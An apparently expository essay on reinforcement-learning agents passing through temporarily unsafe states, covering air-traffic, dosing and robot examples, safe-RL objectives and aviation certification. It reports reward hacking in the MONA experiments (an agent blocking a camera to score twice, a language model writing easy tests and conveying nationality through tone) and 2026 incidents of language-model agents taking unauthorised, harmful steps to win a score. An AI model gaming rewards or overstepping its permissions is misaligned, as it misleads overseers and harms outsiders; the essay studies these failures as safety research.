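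Suppose aircraft A and B are approaching each other at 35,000 feet, while C flies alongside A, 3 miles away, at 34,000. The agent sends A down to 33,000 feet to get clear of B. At 2,000 feet per minute, the descent takes one minute, and A is too close to C throughout. A is properly separated from C at both the starting and final levels, so a check of only those two states would miss the breach. The worst outcome would be for A to stop halfway, at C's altitude and 3 miles from it. A human controller would probably send A up instead. An agent would do the same if its reward penalised the minute beside C heavily enough, but if the reward only counted the final separation, climbing and descending would score equally well.

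The second conflict may also be only a prediction. If the agent turns A towards C's path and plans to turn it back two minutes later, the aircraft never come too close as long as the second instruction arrives. During those two minutes, safety depends on a working radio and a crew that responds promptly. If the message is lost, the predicted conflict would become a real breach. An agent trained in a simulator with perfect communications would not have learned to allow for this. Collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS X are designed for cases where separation has already failed.

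Passengers on aircraft C also bear part of the risk of resolving a conflict between aircraft A and B. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must therefore cover the neighbouring aircraft as well as the one the agent controls. They also warn that several agents acting together may behave unpredictably.

### Bad as harm while it lasts

In some medical treatments, unlike the examples so far, the bad state does damage even if the agent gets through it. Many chemotherapy drugs kill tumour cells but also damage the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. The patient's white-cell count typically reaches its lowest point one to two weeks after a dose and takes another week or two to recover. In the meantime the patient may be ill from the treatment, and an ordinary infection can be fatal.

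An agent choosing the doses would weigh this trade-off much as the agent in the earlier example weighed its three-step crossing. The reward might add points for shrinking the tumour and subtract points for each day with a low white-cell count. If the designer set that penalty too low, the agent would learn to give doses that earn a very high average reward but kill some patients.

The aircraft descending past C should usually keep going, but a course of cancer treatment sometimes has to change partway through. Patients do have a reason to finish the course, because those who stop after the first dose have already had the side effects, and the surviving tumour cells may grow back. But doctors delay or reduce a dose when the white-cell count falls too far, so a system that insisted on completing its planned sequence because the benefit came at the end would be dangerous.

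The agent can't safely try out doses on patients, so it would have to learn from records of past treatment or from a simulated patient. Records contain little about the very aggressive doses that doctors avoid, so the agent could easily overestimate the benefit of those doses. The final outcome wouldn't be enough to judge such a policy, because two policies with the same cure rate could leave patients at serious risk of infection for very different numbers of days.

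Power grids raise a similar problem, but the people who are harmed may not be the ones who benefit. When an operator disconnects one district to stop a blackout from spreading, its residents are certain to lose power, and most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

### When the harm falls on others

*Dynamic Arrival Prioritization With Target Time Management and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Caranti, Ribeiro and Carré, 2025), from Delft and the airline SWISS, measured a mild version of this in training. When Zurich airport has to restrict arrivals, airlines can ask EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to move their flights to earlier or later arrival times. The paper's agents learn which times to request, up to 30 minutes either way. The reward covers passengers' connections, delays to an aircraft's next flight, the airport's night curfew and fairness to other airlines.

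Early in training, the agents tried to move every flight forward. This improved connections, delays and curfew performance, but the fairness score fell sharply because other airlines would have lost out. With more training, the agents made more moderate requests and the fairness score slowly improved. Only the fairness term in the reward discouraged them from continuing to push other airlines' flights back.

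The delays may also have been partly temporary. In a five-day test on a copy of EUROCONTROL's live system, which didn't affect real flights, the average delay rose from about 10 minutes to 12.3. Caranti and colleagues think the increase may not be significant over so few days. Experts at SWISS and EUROCONTROL also believed that after the agent delayed a flight, the slot-allocation system would later assign it a better slot. If they were right, some of the extra delay would have led to earlier arrivals. Either way, the extra delay meant a few more minutes of waiting and didn't threaten safety.

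The consequences can be more serious with language-model agents. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out long tasks on a computer. The model issues commands, the computer runs them, and a score reflects whether the task succeeded. In 2026, AI developers reported that, while pursuing a scored task, some of these agents took unauthorised steps that harmed others.

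The mechanism could be the same as in the other examples. If the reward doesn't include harm to outsiders, the agent isn't penalised for detours that harm them. Any step that improves its chance of a good score is then worth taking under that reward, however much damage it does. The arrival-slot agents would behave the same way without their fairness term.

But these incidents are hard to call temporary bad states, because the harm remains after the agent finishes its task. The mountain car regains its lost ground when it climbs the hill, and an aircraft that recovers from a stall regains its margin, but someone whose systems an agent has damaged is no better off when the task is done. An unauthorised step is also an illegal action in itself. The designer of a stall-recovery system can reasonably argue that losing some height is worth it, because the people on board who face the danger also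 benefit from the escape. Someone running a scored test can't justify harm to a stranger this way, because the stranger doesn't share in the benefit.

It is also uncertain whether such an agent "expects" a better state in the sense used for the other examples. A Q-learner's table shows which action has the highest estimated value and by how much, but some training methods adjust the model's behaviour directly, without giving it a value estimate that an examiner could read afterwards. The same unauthorised step might come from a habit that earned high scores in training, a plan made during the task, or a mistake about what the agent was allowed to do.

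## How training objectives permit or prevent it

A designer who wants to keep the agent out of the three-step crossing can penalize each hazardous step more heavily, limit the average time spent on such steps, score each trip by its worst moment, or stop the agent from counting later rewards. Some of these changes still allow the crossing, and those that prevent it can also prevent detours that a good pilot would take.

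### Raising the penalty

With a cost of c per hazardous step and a discount factor of 0.95, the crossing is worth

8.57 − 2.85c

The safe alternative is worth 5, so the agent crosses the hazard as long as the penalty c is below about 1.25. Raising c from 1.24 to 1.26 cuts the agent's time in the hazard from three steps to none. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 lowers the agent's score but makes no one safer, because the agent still crosses.

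The largest penalty per step at which the agent will still cross the hazard also depends on what else it could do. If the alternative is worth 2 instead of 5, the limit is about 2.3. If the alternative is flying into a hillside, which the designer rates at −20, the limit is about 10. With a penalty of 3 per step, the agent would therefore stay out of the hazard when crossing gained it only a few points, but would still cross to avoid the hillside. This flexibility, which a flat ban lacks, is the main argument for penalties. However, the relative sizes of the penalties and rewards have to be right in every situation the agent might meet, and the designer usually has to set them without a list of those situations.

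An applicant who reports only that the reward penalises hazardous states has told the certifier little about whether the agent will enter them. The certifier also needs to know the size of the penalty, the discount factor, and the value of the states the agent can reach by passing through the hazardous ones.

### Unsafe states that end the episode

Most results on how large a penalty must be apply to unsafe states that end the episode. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) use an earlier definition of an *error state* as a terminal state where the agent's control ends with damage or injury. The risk of any other state is the probability that the policy ends in an error state from there.

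A temporary bad state can't be an error state under this definition, because the agent leaves it and carries on. Suppose again that each of the three steps of the crossing carries a 1% chance of an accident, which is an error state. The agent's risk is then about 3% before the first step, 2% before the second and 1% before the third. If the chance of an accident is zero, so is the risk, however small the safety margin. Because the definition covers harm but not hazard, a claim that an agent never entered an unsafe state may mean only that it never crashed.

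*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't a violation itself but leads to one whatever the agent does. The paper's example is a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. The engineer lists only the violations, and the agent has to learn which states are irrecoverable by predicting a few steps ahead.

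In their mathematics, an agent that commits a violation stays in that state forever and pays a penalty at every step. Suppose every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. The best policy then avoids both kinds of state if

penalty > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards the agent can receive in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11 per step if the point of no return comes at most 10 steps before the crash. If it can come 100 steps before, the figure is 1.73, because the agent can collect more reward on the way and discounts the crash more heavily.

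The result assumes that actions have no random effects. It rules out fatal states but permits temporary bad ones unless the engineer lists them as violations. If the engineer lists a stall, the calculation treats the aircraft as stalled forever, and the agent never learns that it could have recovered.

#### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for entering unsafe states that should work whatever the task's other rewards are. It starts with a small problem in which a weak penalty fails. The agent loses a point for every step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that ends the episode is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only the usual point, the best policy goes straight there because that stops the losses sooner. Any penalty heavier than 2 fixes this. If the agent's actions sometimes fail, it takes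 longer to reach the goal and the penalty has to be heavier.

Their *Minmax penalty* takes account of both distance and chance:

Minmax penalty = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. The *diameter* is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The gap between two policies is the largest difference, over all starting states, in their chances of ending safely. Controllability is the smallest gap over all pairs of policies.

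According to the theorem on the Minmax penalty, if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this penalty, every optimal policy minimises the probability of ending there. If the reward is above the penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe.

The crossing example shows how far the Minmax penalty can exceed what a task needs. If there is no discounting and the agent receives the 10 points with the last step, rewards run from −1 to 9. The longest expected episode is 2.97 steps. The agent has only two policies, crossing and staying out, and their chances of ending safely differ by 0.0297. The Minmax penalty is therefore −10 × 2.97 / 0.0297, or −1,000, although a penalty of 60 for an accident is enough to keep this agent out. The Minmax penalty is larger because it also covers tasks with the same range of rewards that favour crossing much more strongly.

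The example also suggests that the second half of the theorem is too strong. The optimal policy is still safe with a penalty of 100, which is far milder than 1,000. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found safe policies at some milder penalties when they tested the small problem. A safety case would rely on the first half of the theorem, which this objection doesn't affect.

If the unsafe state is defined as the accident itself, an agent trained with this penalty takes the route with the lowest chance of an accident. It will enter a hazardous state only if the alternative is more dangerous, so it would lower an aircraft's nose to escape a stall but wouldn't take a riskier route to save ten minutes. The drawback is that no benefit can justify any increase in risk, so an airliner operated this way would never take off.

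Calculating the diameter and controllability requires knowing every policy, so the practical version of the method estimates the penalty during training from the agent's highest and lowest value estimates. Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried it on a grid with a lava cell, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random. With light penalties the agent kept falling into the lava, and heavy ones slowed its learning. The estimated penalty achieved a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

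They then tested the penalty in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the episode. Over 10 runs, three comparison methods learned policies that made the robot rush for the goal and often hit a hazard, although two of them had a cost limit of zero. The agent with the Minmax penalty failed far less often, but its returns were lower.

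In a further test, touching a hazard didn't end the episode, and the agent received the penalty for every step it spent inside one. This is the closest of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' tests to a temporary bad state, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover it. The agent still spent less time in hazards than the other agents, but it struggled to collect reward.

### Budgets for time in hazards

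A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the danger separate from the reward. The designer assigns a cost to hazardous steps and sets a budget, and the agent solves

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ cost₀ + cost₁ + cost₂ + … ] ≤ budget

where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the budget allows an average of one hazardous step per episode, and the crossing takes three. The best policy then crosses with probability one third and otherwise stays out. Its average return is about 5.24, compared with 5 for always staying out and 5.72 for always crossing. When it does cross, it spends as long in the hazard as it would without a budget.

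The randomness also makes the policy harder to examine, even after the developers freeze it. Given the same input, the policy only sometimes enters a temporarily bad state to reach a good one, so a record of its actions has to include probabilities.

Many training methods enforce the budget with an adjustable penalty, the *Lagrange multiplier*, which they raise when the agent exceeds the budget and lower when it stays under. If the method discounts costs like rewards, the multiplier in this example should settle where the total penalty for a hazardous step is about 1.25, because crossing and staying out are then equally good. Just below that value the best policy always crosses, and just above it the best policy never does. A learner can therefore swing between always crossing, which exceeds the budget, and never crossing, even though the required average lies in between.

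In the test where hazards didn't end the episode, Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave their comparison methods a limit of 25 units per 1,000-step episode, a figure taken from the original Safety Gym benchmark. Safety Gym normally counts one unit for each step in a hazard, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in hazards and stay within the limit. The limit is also an average, so a robot that spent every step of one episode in a hazard would comply if it avoided hazards for the next 39 episodes.

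In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets because a policy can stay within budget and still fail catastrophically on a particular run. They require the probability of ever entering a listed failure state to be exactly zero.

Under a zero budget, whether the agent is allowed to cross depends on what the designer lists. If the list contains only accidents, the agent can cross any number of times provided that crossing never causes one, but it cannot cross at all if each step carries a 1% chance of an accident. If the list includes the hazardous steps themselves, crossing is forbidden even when it is certain to succeed. A zero budget therefore rules out a temporary bad state only if somebody has already identified that state as bad.

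### Scoring by the worst moment

Penalties and budgets both work on totals, so a good enough ending can offset bad states earlier in an episode, and a safe episode can offset a dangerous one. Methods based on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a technique from control theory, instead score a trajectory by its worst moment.

The designer defines a safety margin q(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in hazardous ones. The *safety Bellman equation* for an agent whose actions have no random effects is

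value(s) = min{ q(s), max over a of value(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will meet from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. The equation contains no sum, so nothing that happens later can raise the score above the margin in the present state.

An agent that only avoids hazards has no reason to go anywhere. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, also give the *reach-avoid Bellman equation*, which adds a function r(s) that is positive at the goal:

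value(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of value(s′) } }

The result is positive if the agent can reach the goal without entering a hazard first. Suppose the margin is −1 on the hazardous steps of the crossing and +1 everywhere else, and r is 10 in the far state, 5 in the safe alternative and negative elsewhere. Crossing then scores −1 and staying out scores 1. Raising r in the far state to ten million would not change the score for crossing.

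The agent can still enter a bad state if every other route includes a worse one. Suppose a stall has a margin of −1 and a crash has a margin of −10. A pilot who lowers the nose passes through the stall and recovers, scoring −1, while one who keeps pulling back eventually crashes, scoring −10. The objective therefore favours recovery. If the designer gives every bad state the same margin, the two outcomes score equally and the safety equation does not favour recovery.

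Duration, however, hardly matters, because a second at a margin of −1 and an hour at −1 have the same worst moment. Researchers add a discount factor during training to help the calculation converge. This gives the present state some extra weight, but the extra weight shrinks as the factor approaches 1.

#### After the goal, and under uncertainty

A reach-avoid score also ignores whatever happens after the agent reaches the goal. In a small grid test by Sharpless and colleagues, some agents avoided the obstacle and reached the goal but ended up where a later collision was inevitable. Here the good state comes before the bad one. To prevent this, they replace r(s) with the smaller of r(s) and the state's safety value, so that reaching the goal counts only if the agent can stay safe afterwards.

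Sharpless and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and a simulated F-16, which had to fly into a target area without crashing afterwards. Over 1,000 test runs per task, the method came first or second in every task against 10 others. Most of the others often reached the goal or stayed safe, but few did both as the tasks became harder. When random disturbances were added to a running robot, the method's best success rate was 8% to 22% ahead of the next best up to moderate levels of disturbance. At the highest level, all the methods did equally badly. The exact theory covers only problems without randomness, so these results support an approximation.

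For some of these problems, the best action also depends on the past. A robot might be right to drive through a minor hazard to reach its target, but not if it has already been there. Sharpless and colleagues therefore include the best reward and worst penalty so far in the state. An examiner who recorded only the robot's position would see it act differently in what looked like the same state.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for random effects by requiring that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. Within that limit, the agent keeps its running costs as low as it can. If only an accident counts as unsafe, the crossing succeeds about 97% of the time, so it is allowed at a threshold of 95% but not at 99%. If the hazardous steps themselves count as unsafe, every crossing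 fails the test. A threshold of 90% would still let an agent cross in one episode out of ten if that saves enough, much as a budget would.

Their value equation has the same shape, with the signs reversed so that low values are good:

value(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ × E[value(s′)] } }

Here h is M in an unsafe state and −M elsewhere, while g is −M at the goal and positive elsewhere, for a fixed positive M. If the value is negative, dividing it by −M gives a lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting lowers this bound as the goal gets further away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is only about 37% for a policy that always succeeds in exactly 100 steps. Pan and colleagues add a correction for this during training and report lower costs in simulation with consistently high success rates. An applicant who used the uncorrected figure as evidence for a long flight would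 greatly understate the policy's chance of success.

### Shorter horizons and advance approval

If the discount factor is zero, the first step of the crossing is worth −1 and the agent has no reason to take it. The mountain car would never back up the hill either. A short horizon removes useful detours as well as harmful ones, unless something else accounts for later consequences.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer supply it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. At each step the agent maximises only

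reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but the estimate must not depend on what happened after the action.

Suppose the safe alternative gives its 5 points of reward at once and gets no approval. The agent will then take the first step of the crossing only if the overseer gives that step more than 6 points of approval. An overseer who predicted the future correctly would give 0.95 × 7.08, or about 6.72, and the agent would cross just as an ordinary learner would. MONA therefore permits temporary bad states, but training can reinforce one only if the overseer judged beforehand that it was worthwhile, whereas ordinary training relies on the agent's own estimate.

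#### Tests of the method

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designer wouldn't want. One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, has much the same structure as the crossing. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, and the extra steps lose the agent a few hundredths of a point, so only an agent that counts later rewards has a reason to do it.

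Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and the fully short-sighted agent didn't. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, which made blocking more likely. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent reproduction, reports reward hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. The experiment used a four-by-four board, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

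The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that it never saw.

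In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through its tone. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described her finances favourably when she was Welsh but expressed concern about how little she had left when she was English. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

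The rule against using outcomes was essential. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval signal. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and the hacking returned. An overseer who approves a detour because a simulator shows that it ends well may reintroduce the same problem.

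MONA also does not prevent undesirable actions that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers. MONA could likewise fail to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre that fits into one time step, so the designer has to choose steps that the overseer can judge properly.

### The price of prohibition

In the crossing example, the agent loses 0.72 of a possible 5.72 points under a ban, or about 13%. If the 10 points on the far side represent a few minutes saved, most people would happily accept that loss.

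Oh and colleagues argue that strict safety need not reduce long-run performance. They train the agent behind a filter, a component that replaces an action only if that action would make a later failure possible, and prove that the agent can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. But if the hazardous steps count as failures, the best safe policy in the example is worth 5, so the theorem guarantees only 5. Gaining the other 0.72 requires steps that this definition rules out, so no filter can recover it.

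Their experiments also don't test how much return is lost when a filter blocks a useful detour through bad states. A simulated car had to reach a goal between pillars, or drive fast around a circle inside four walls. With the stricter of two filters, it had no violations in five training runs on either task, and its final return matched or beat that of ordinary training. It also learned faster on the circle, probably because it didn't waste time driving into walls. But in ordinary training, hitting a wall or a pillar ended the episode, so even an unfiltered car could not raise its return by passing through a violation.

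Forbidding bad states during training can also stop the agent from finding better behaviour. García and Fernández start with a controller that is safe but mediocre and add small random changes to its actions. Without these changes, their robot never falls off a cliff, but it doesn't improve either. Thomas and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their safety proof uses the most pessimistic of several predictions, but in practice they used the average because it worked better. They suspected that the pessimistic prediction was too cautious and harmed exploration.

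How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends heavily on the overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an overseer with perfect foresight produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time, while the best version with a learned overseer produced it only 11.9% of the time. Neither agent hacked its reward, so counting violations alone would not have revealed the difference. These were small trial runs, and the second agent probably did worse because it hadn't learned enough.

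Even a good overseer will reject some good moves. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they considered the dangers limited. That advice predates the 2026 incidents in which language-model agents took unauthorised steps while pursuing a score.

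A ban may also shift the danger to another behaviour. Demir and colleagues' agent, for example, learned to fly upside down in response to a limit on negative g. The new manoeuvre may well be better, but nobody had chosen it, and a check for negative g alone would have missed it.

Forbidding temporarily bad states does the most harm when passing through one is the only way to reach a good state. The mountain car would never reach the top if its designer forbade it to move away from its goal. If a stalled aeroplane's controller is forbidden to give up height, the aeroplane can't recover and still loses height.

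## The proposal to declare and assess temporary bad states

An authority can also leave the training objective unchanged and require the applicant to disclose which temporarily bad states the agent enters. Ribeiro and colleagues propose this for air transport. Their proposal is not binding, and its detailed requirements for the most dangerous applications conflict with the idea of declaring bad states.

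### The four levels

The Delft researchers sort applications into four levels, from D to A, according to the worst foreseeable result. They took the severity scale from the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency. An application's level depends on its safety-criticality and its autonomy, meaning how far it decides without a person. They rate crew scheduling low on criticality and control of an aircraft's attitude high. An applicant who is unsure has to choose the higher level, and each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed similar criteria for AI systems, authority and safety impact, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article.

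The level is assigned to the application rather than to the bad state. If drifting 200 feet from an assigned altitude counts as bad, a level A autopilot that drifts that far for a few seconds faces the same rule as one that stalls the aircraft.

### What the applicant must show

The applicant has to declare temporary bad states, assess their risk, and state how close the agent's actions could bring the aircraft or its surroundings to a fatal situation. For safety-critical applications, Ribeiro and colleagues would bar fatal and nearly fatal states and restrict the agent to "safe" ones.

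They ask for two analyses as evidence. A *state-to-action mapping* records which action the agent takes in each state it will commonly meet in service. It should show that the agent takes no illegal actions, and show when it chooses to enter a temporary bad state. An *action sequence analysis* then follows those actions over time to show that the agent ends up in a safe and desired state.

A mapping covers one action at a time, so it can't show whether a bad state is temporary. The sequence analysis can, but the researchers ask only that it show the final state is good. An applicant could truthfully report that an aircraft descending past its neighbour ends up properly separated, and leave out the minute when the two were too close. The sequence analysis should therefore cover every state along the way.

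The requirements for actions and hazards increase with the level:

| Level | Worst foreseeable result | Evidence about actions | Evidence about hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, minor | Thinner safety margins that a person can make up for | Mapping of the most common states; no illegal actions | Applicant's declaration that the system is robust and that tests covered a fair number of cases |
| C, major | Less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | Mapping and sequence analysis of the most common states; no illegal actions in the expected uses | Extensive robustness tests over the expected range of operations |
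| B, hazardous | Loss of safe operation or control, possibly with deaths | As for C, and no temporary bad states | As for C, with safeguards against rare events |
| A, catastrophic | Loss of safe operation or control, possibly with many deaths | As for B, but not limited to common states; safeguards against undesirable actions; contingency plans | Tests over all ranges of operation and worst cases; safeguards that predict hazards and anything outside the tested range |

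### The conflict between the text and the tables

The main text by Ribeiro and colleagues allows an agent to enter a temporary bad state if the applicant has declared it and assessed its risk. But their tables require applicants at levels A and B to show that the agent doesn't enter such states. Read literally, this means that a level B applicant who declares one is declaring a failure to comply. The requirements for levels C and D don't mention these states, so a level D applicant can meet every requirement in the tables without declaring anything.

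One way to reconcile them is to follow the tables, so that applicants would declare bad states at levels C and D and the certifier would refuse them at levels A and B. This fits the demand for "safe" states in safety-critical applications, provided that a bad state can't be safe. But the researchers put anything that controls an aircraft's path and attitude in their highest class of criticality, which would include a stall-recovery agent. That agent has to descend to recover from the stall, and most people would count the descent as a bad state.

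Alternatively, the ban at levels B and A could cover only states that the applicant hasn't declared. A stall-recovery agent could then be approved, as long as its descent isn't nearly fatal. The tables don't contain the word "undeclared", but this reading makes better sense of the proposal as a whole. Otherwise the duty to declare would apply only to the applications that need it least, where the worst result is discomfort or a few injuries.

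Another problem with level B is that its evidence covers only the most common states. Stalls are rare in airline flying, so an agent that enters a bad state only during a stall could pass at level B without anyone checking how it behaves in one. The researchers probably did not intend this, since a dangerous detour is most likely to be worth taking in a rare situation.

A small amendment would remove most of the conflict. Applicants at every level would declare temporary bad states, and those at levels B and A would also show that the agent enters no undeclared ones. The ban on nearly fatal states would still apply, but it would first need a definition of "nearly fatal".

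### What is missing

Ribeiro and colleagues don't define "bad". It could mean a breach of an operating rule, a reduced safety margin, or anything a pilot would rather avoid. An applicant who picks a narrow definition will have little to declare. The researchers acknowledge that identifying unsafe states is hard, especially when nobody fully understands how the environment behaves.

The proposal also doesn't give a method for the risk assessment. The applicant has to simulate hazards and rare events, and declare how well it understands their impact and probability. But there is no rule for combining severity, probability and time spent in the state, and no level of risk at which the certifier should refuse. The list of required documents includes the policy's files, the simulator's code and an analysis of the agent's response time, but not the declaration.

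The proposal also lacks a worked example. Ribeiro and colleagues said their most immediate next step was to apply the framework to aviation systems in the final stage of development. No published trial or revision of the framework had been found by October 2026, though one may exist. The agents that request arrival slots at Zurich would be a natural candidate for a trial, because their mistakes cause delays rather than crashes.

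### A similar case from York

The closest thing to a worked example comes from outside aviation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning. It doesn't cite the Delft proposal, but its example includes a bad region that engineers identified beforehand, with a time limit on it.

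A simulated wheeled vehicle must deliver goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where a hazard such as radiation might damage the goods. A short stay in a zone may do no immediate harm, but a hazard study found that about 20 time steps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. The engineers therefore required the vehicle to spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone. They also required it to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and to hit the obstacle on at most 10%.

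The reward is based on progress towards the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in a zone and 10 for a collision. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would turn the penalties into bonuses.) The penalty for the twenty-first step in a zone is the same as for the first, although the hazard study found that the danger becomes substantial at about 20 steps. The reward also omits the time limit given in the requirements.

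| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent team's 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Independent team's mathematical model, built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Independent team's 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the independent team started it 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. From those positions, it violated both the time limit and the requirement to reach the goal. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

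The time limit applies to each mission, but the results are averages, so even the apparent passes don't show that the vehicle kept to it. The published average for the 500 random trials is consistent with as many as 369 missions spending 21 steps in a zone and the rest spending almost none, though that pattern is unlikely. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to a single stay or to the whole mission. A vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of three zones would meet a limit on single stays but far exceed one on the whole mission.

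The results also don't show why the vehicle entered the zones. It may have learned that crossing them was a worthwhile shortcut, or it may just have driven badly, which is quite possible for a policy that fails four missions out of ten. A useful declaration would have to distinguish the two.

### The argument for declaration

Several arguments support declaring temporary bad states, and each faces a serious objection. None of the objections is sufficient reason to reject the proposal, but they change what a declaration should contain.

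#### Rewards and the certifier's judgement

An agent's reward may not reflect how serious a certifier would consider a danger, as both the three-step crossing and the York vehicle show. A declaration lets someone outside the project judge the bad state by a different standard.

If the reward is wrong, the applicant should correct it rather than declare the behaviour it produces. Suppose an applicant declares that its agent nearly stalls the aircraft to save ten minutes, and attaches a risk assessment. If the certifier approves the behaviour on that basis, it has allowed something it should have banned. By that stage the applicant has probably spent years on the system, so the certifier will be under pressure to accept a bad idea if it is well documented.

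Declaring a state doesn't oblige the certifier to approve it, though, and a certifier can't ban a manoeuvre they don't know about. The better answer to the objection is to require the applicant to declare also what the agent gains by entering the state and what it would do otherwise. The certifier could then tell whether the agent enters the state to escape rising ground or to save ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues don't ask for this information, and without it the objection is fairly strong.

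*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) describes three properties that an applicant for approval should demonstrate: the defined behaviour is what people want, the system carries it out correctly, and anything the system does beyond the definition has no unacceptable effect. Declaring a temporary bad state makes it part of the defined behaviour, so people can argue about whether they want it. Otherwise it counts as behaviour beyond the definition, and its safety depends on somebody noticing it.

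#### Outcomes, routes and the number of states

A test that records only how a manoeuvre ends gives the same result for a safe route and a dangerous one. Imrie and colleagues argue that single pairs of states and actions are hard to judge as safe, and that engineers should analyse sequences of steps instead. Their tests could measure the time spent in unsafe zones only because the hazard study had already identified those zones.

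The difficulty is the number of states. If ten variables describe a flight and an engineer divides each into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. At levels B and A, Ribeiro and colleagues would limit a neural-network policy to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. Taken literally, this limit would rule out flying, because a real flight will practically never repeat a tested state exactly.

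Applicants can avoid the list by declaring regions and limits instead. A declaration for a stall-recovery agent might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Region:** airspeed below the stall speed, at least 5,000 feet above the ground
- **Limits:** no more than 8 seconds and 1,000 feet of lost height
- **Reason for entry:** to regain flying speed after a stall
- **Exit:** airspeed above the stall speed and rising, with the wings level

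This covers an enormous number of states in a few lines. It is also easy to refute, because a single nine-second test run disproves it. Such a run would not be detectable from an average of six seconds over a thousand runs.

However, a short declaration can still be hard to prove. The applicant also has to show that the agent doesn't enter any bad regions other than the declared ones, which still means searching the ten billion combinations. Proving that tests cover so many dimensions is a research problem, and is the subject of *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

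Applicants will also be tempted to declare very large regions, because an agent is less likely to leave them. A declaration such as "any airspeed below 200 knots" would be almost useless. A certifier should therefore ask for the smallest region that the agent needs, and treat a large one as a sign that the applicant doesn't know which states the agent enters.

#### The way out, and what retraining does to it

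A bad state is temporary only if the agent can leave it in the real environment. The agent learned to leave the state using an aircraft that responded at a certain speed, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the agent acts as if this performance will stay constant. If the real aircraft responds so slowly that the three-step crossing takes six steps, the chance of an accident roughly doubles. With a declared limit of three steps, the problem would become apparent on the fourth step.

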